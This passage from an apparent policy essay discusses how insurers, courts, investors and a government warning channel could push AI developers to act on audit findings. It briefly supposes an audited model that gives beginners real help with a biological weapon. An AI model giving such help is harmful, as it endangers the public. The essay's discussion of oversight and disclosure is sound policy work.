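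Insurers could charge more for an unaudited model or refuse to cover it, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer did with badly rated plants. This would work only if developers needed the insurance. The largest might bear ordinary losses themselves, and no policy would cover the full cost of a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to governments to carry explicit coverage. Without such a requirement, insurers would have more influence over the businesses that use AI than over the companies that train it.

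Courts could act on a finding after someone had been harmed. A developer that released a model despite a published warning would find it harder to argue that the damage was unforeseeable. Investors may sue too. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed for a public listing. US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about important facts, so if an audit contradicted a company's claims about its safeguards, its lawyers would have to take the audit seriously even if its engineers didn't. Lawsuits take years, though, and can't undo the harm.

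Customers, insurers and courts can make carelessness more expensive, which should improve most cards over time, but they are too slow for an emergency. If an auditor finds on day 25 that a model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon, the body needs to reach an official who can act before day 30. The body should agree in advance with CAISI and the Commerce Department on who will receive the warning, what evidence they need and how soon they will answer. If the government does nothing, the body should publish that it gave a warning and when, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
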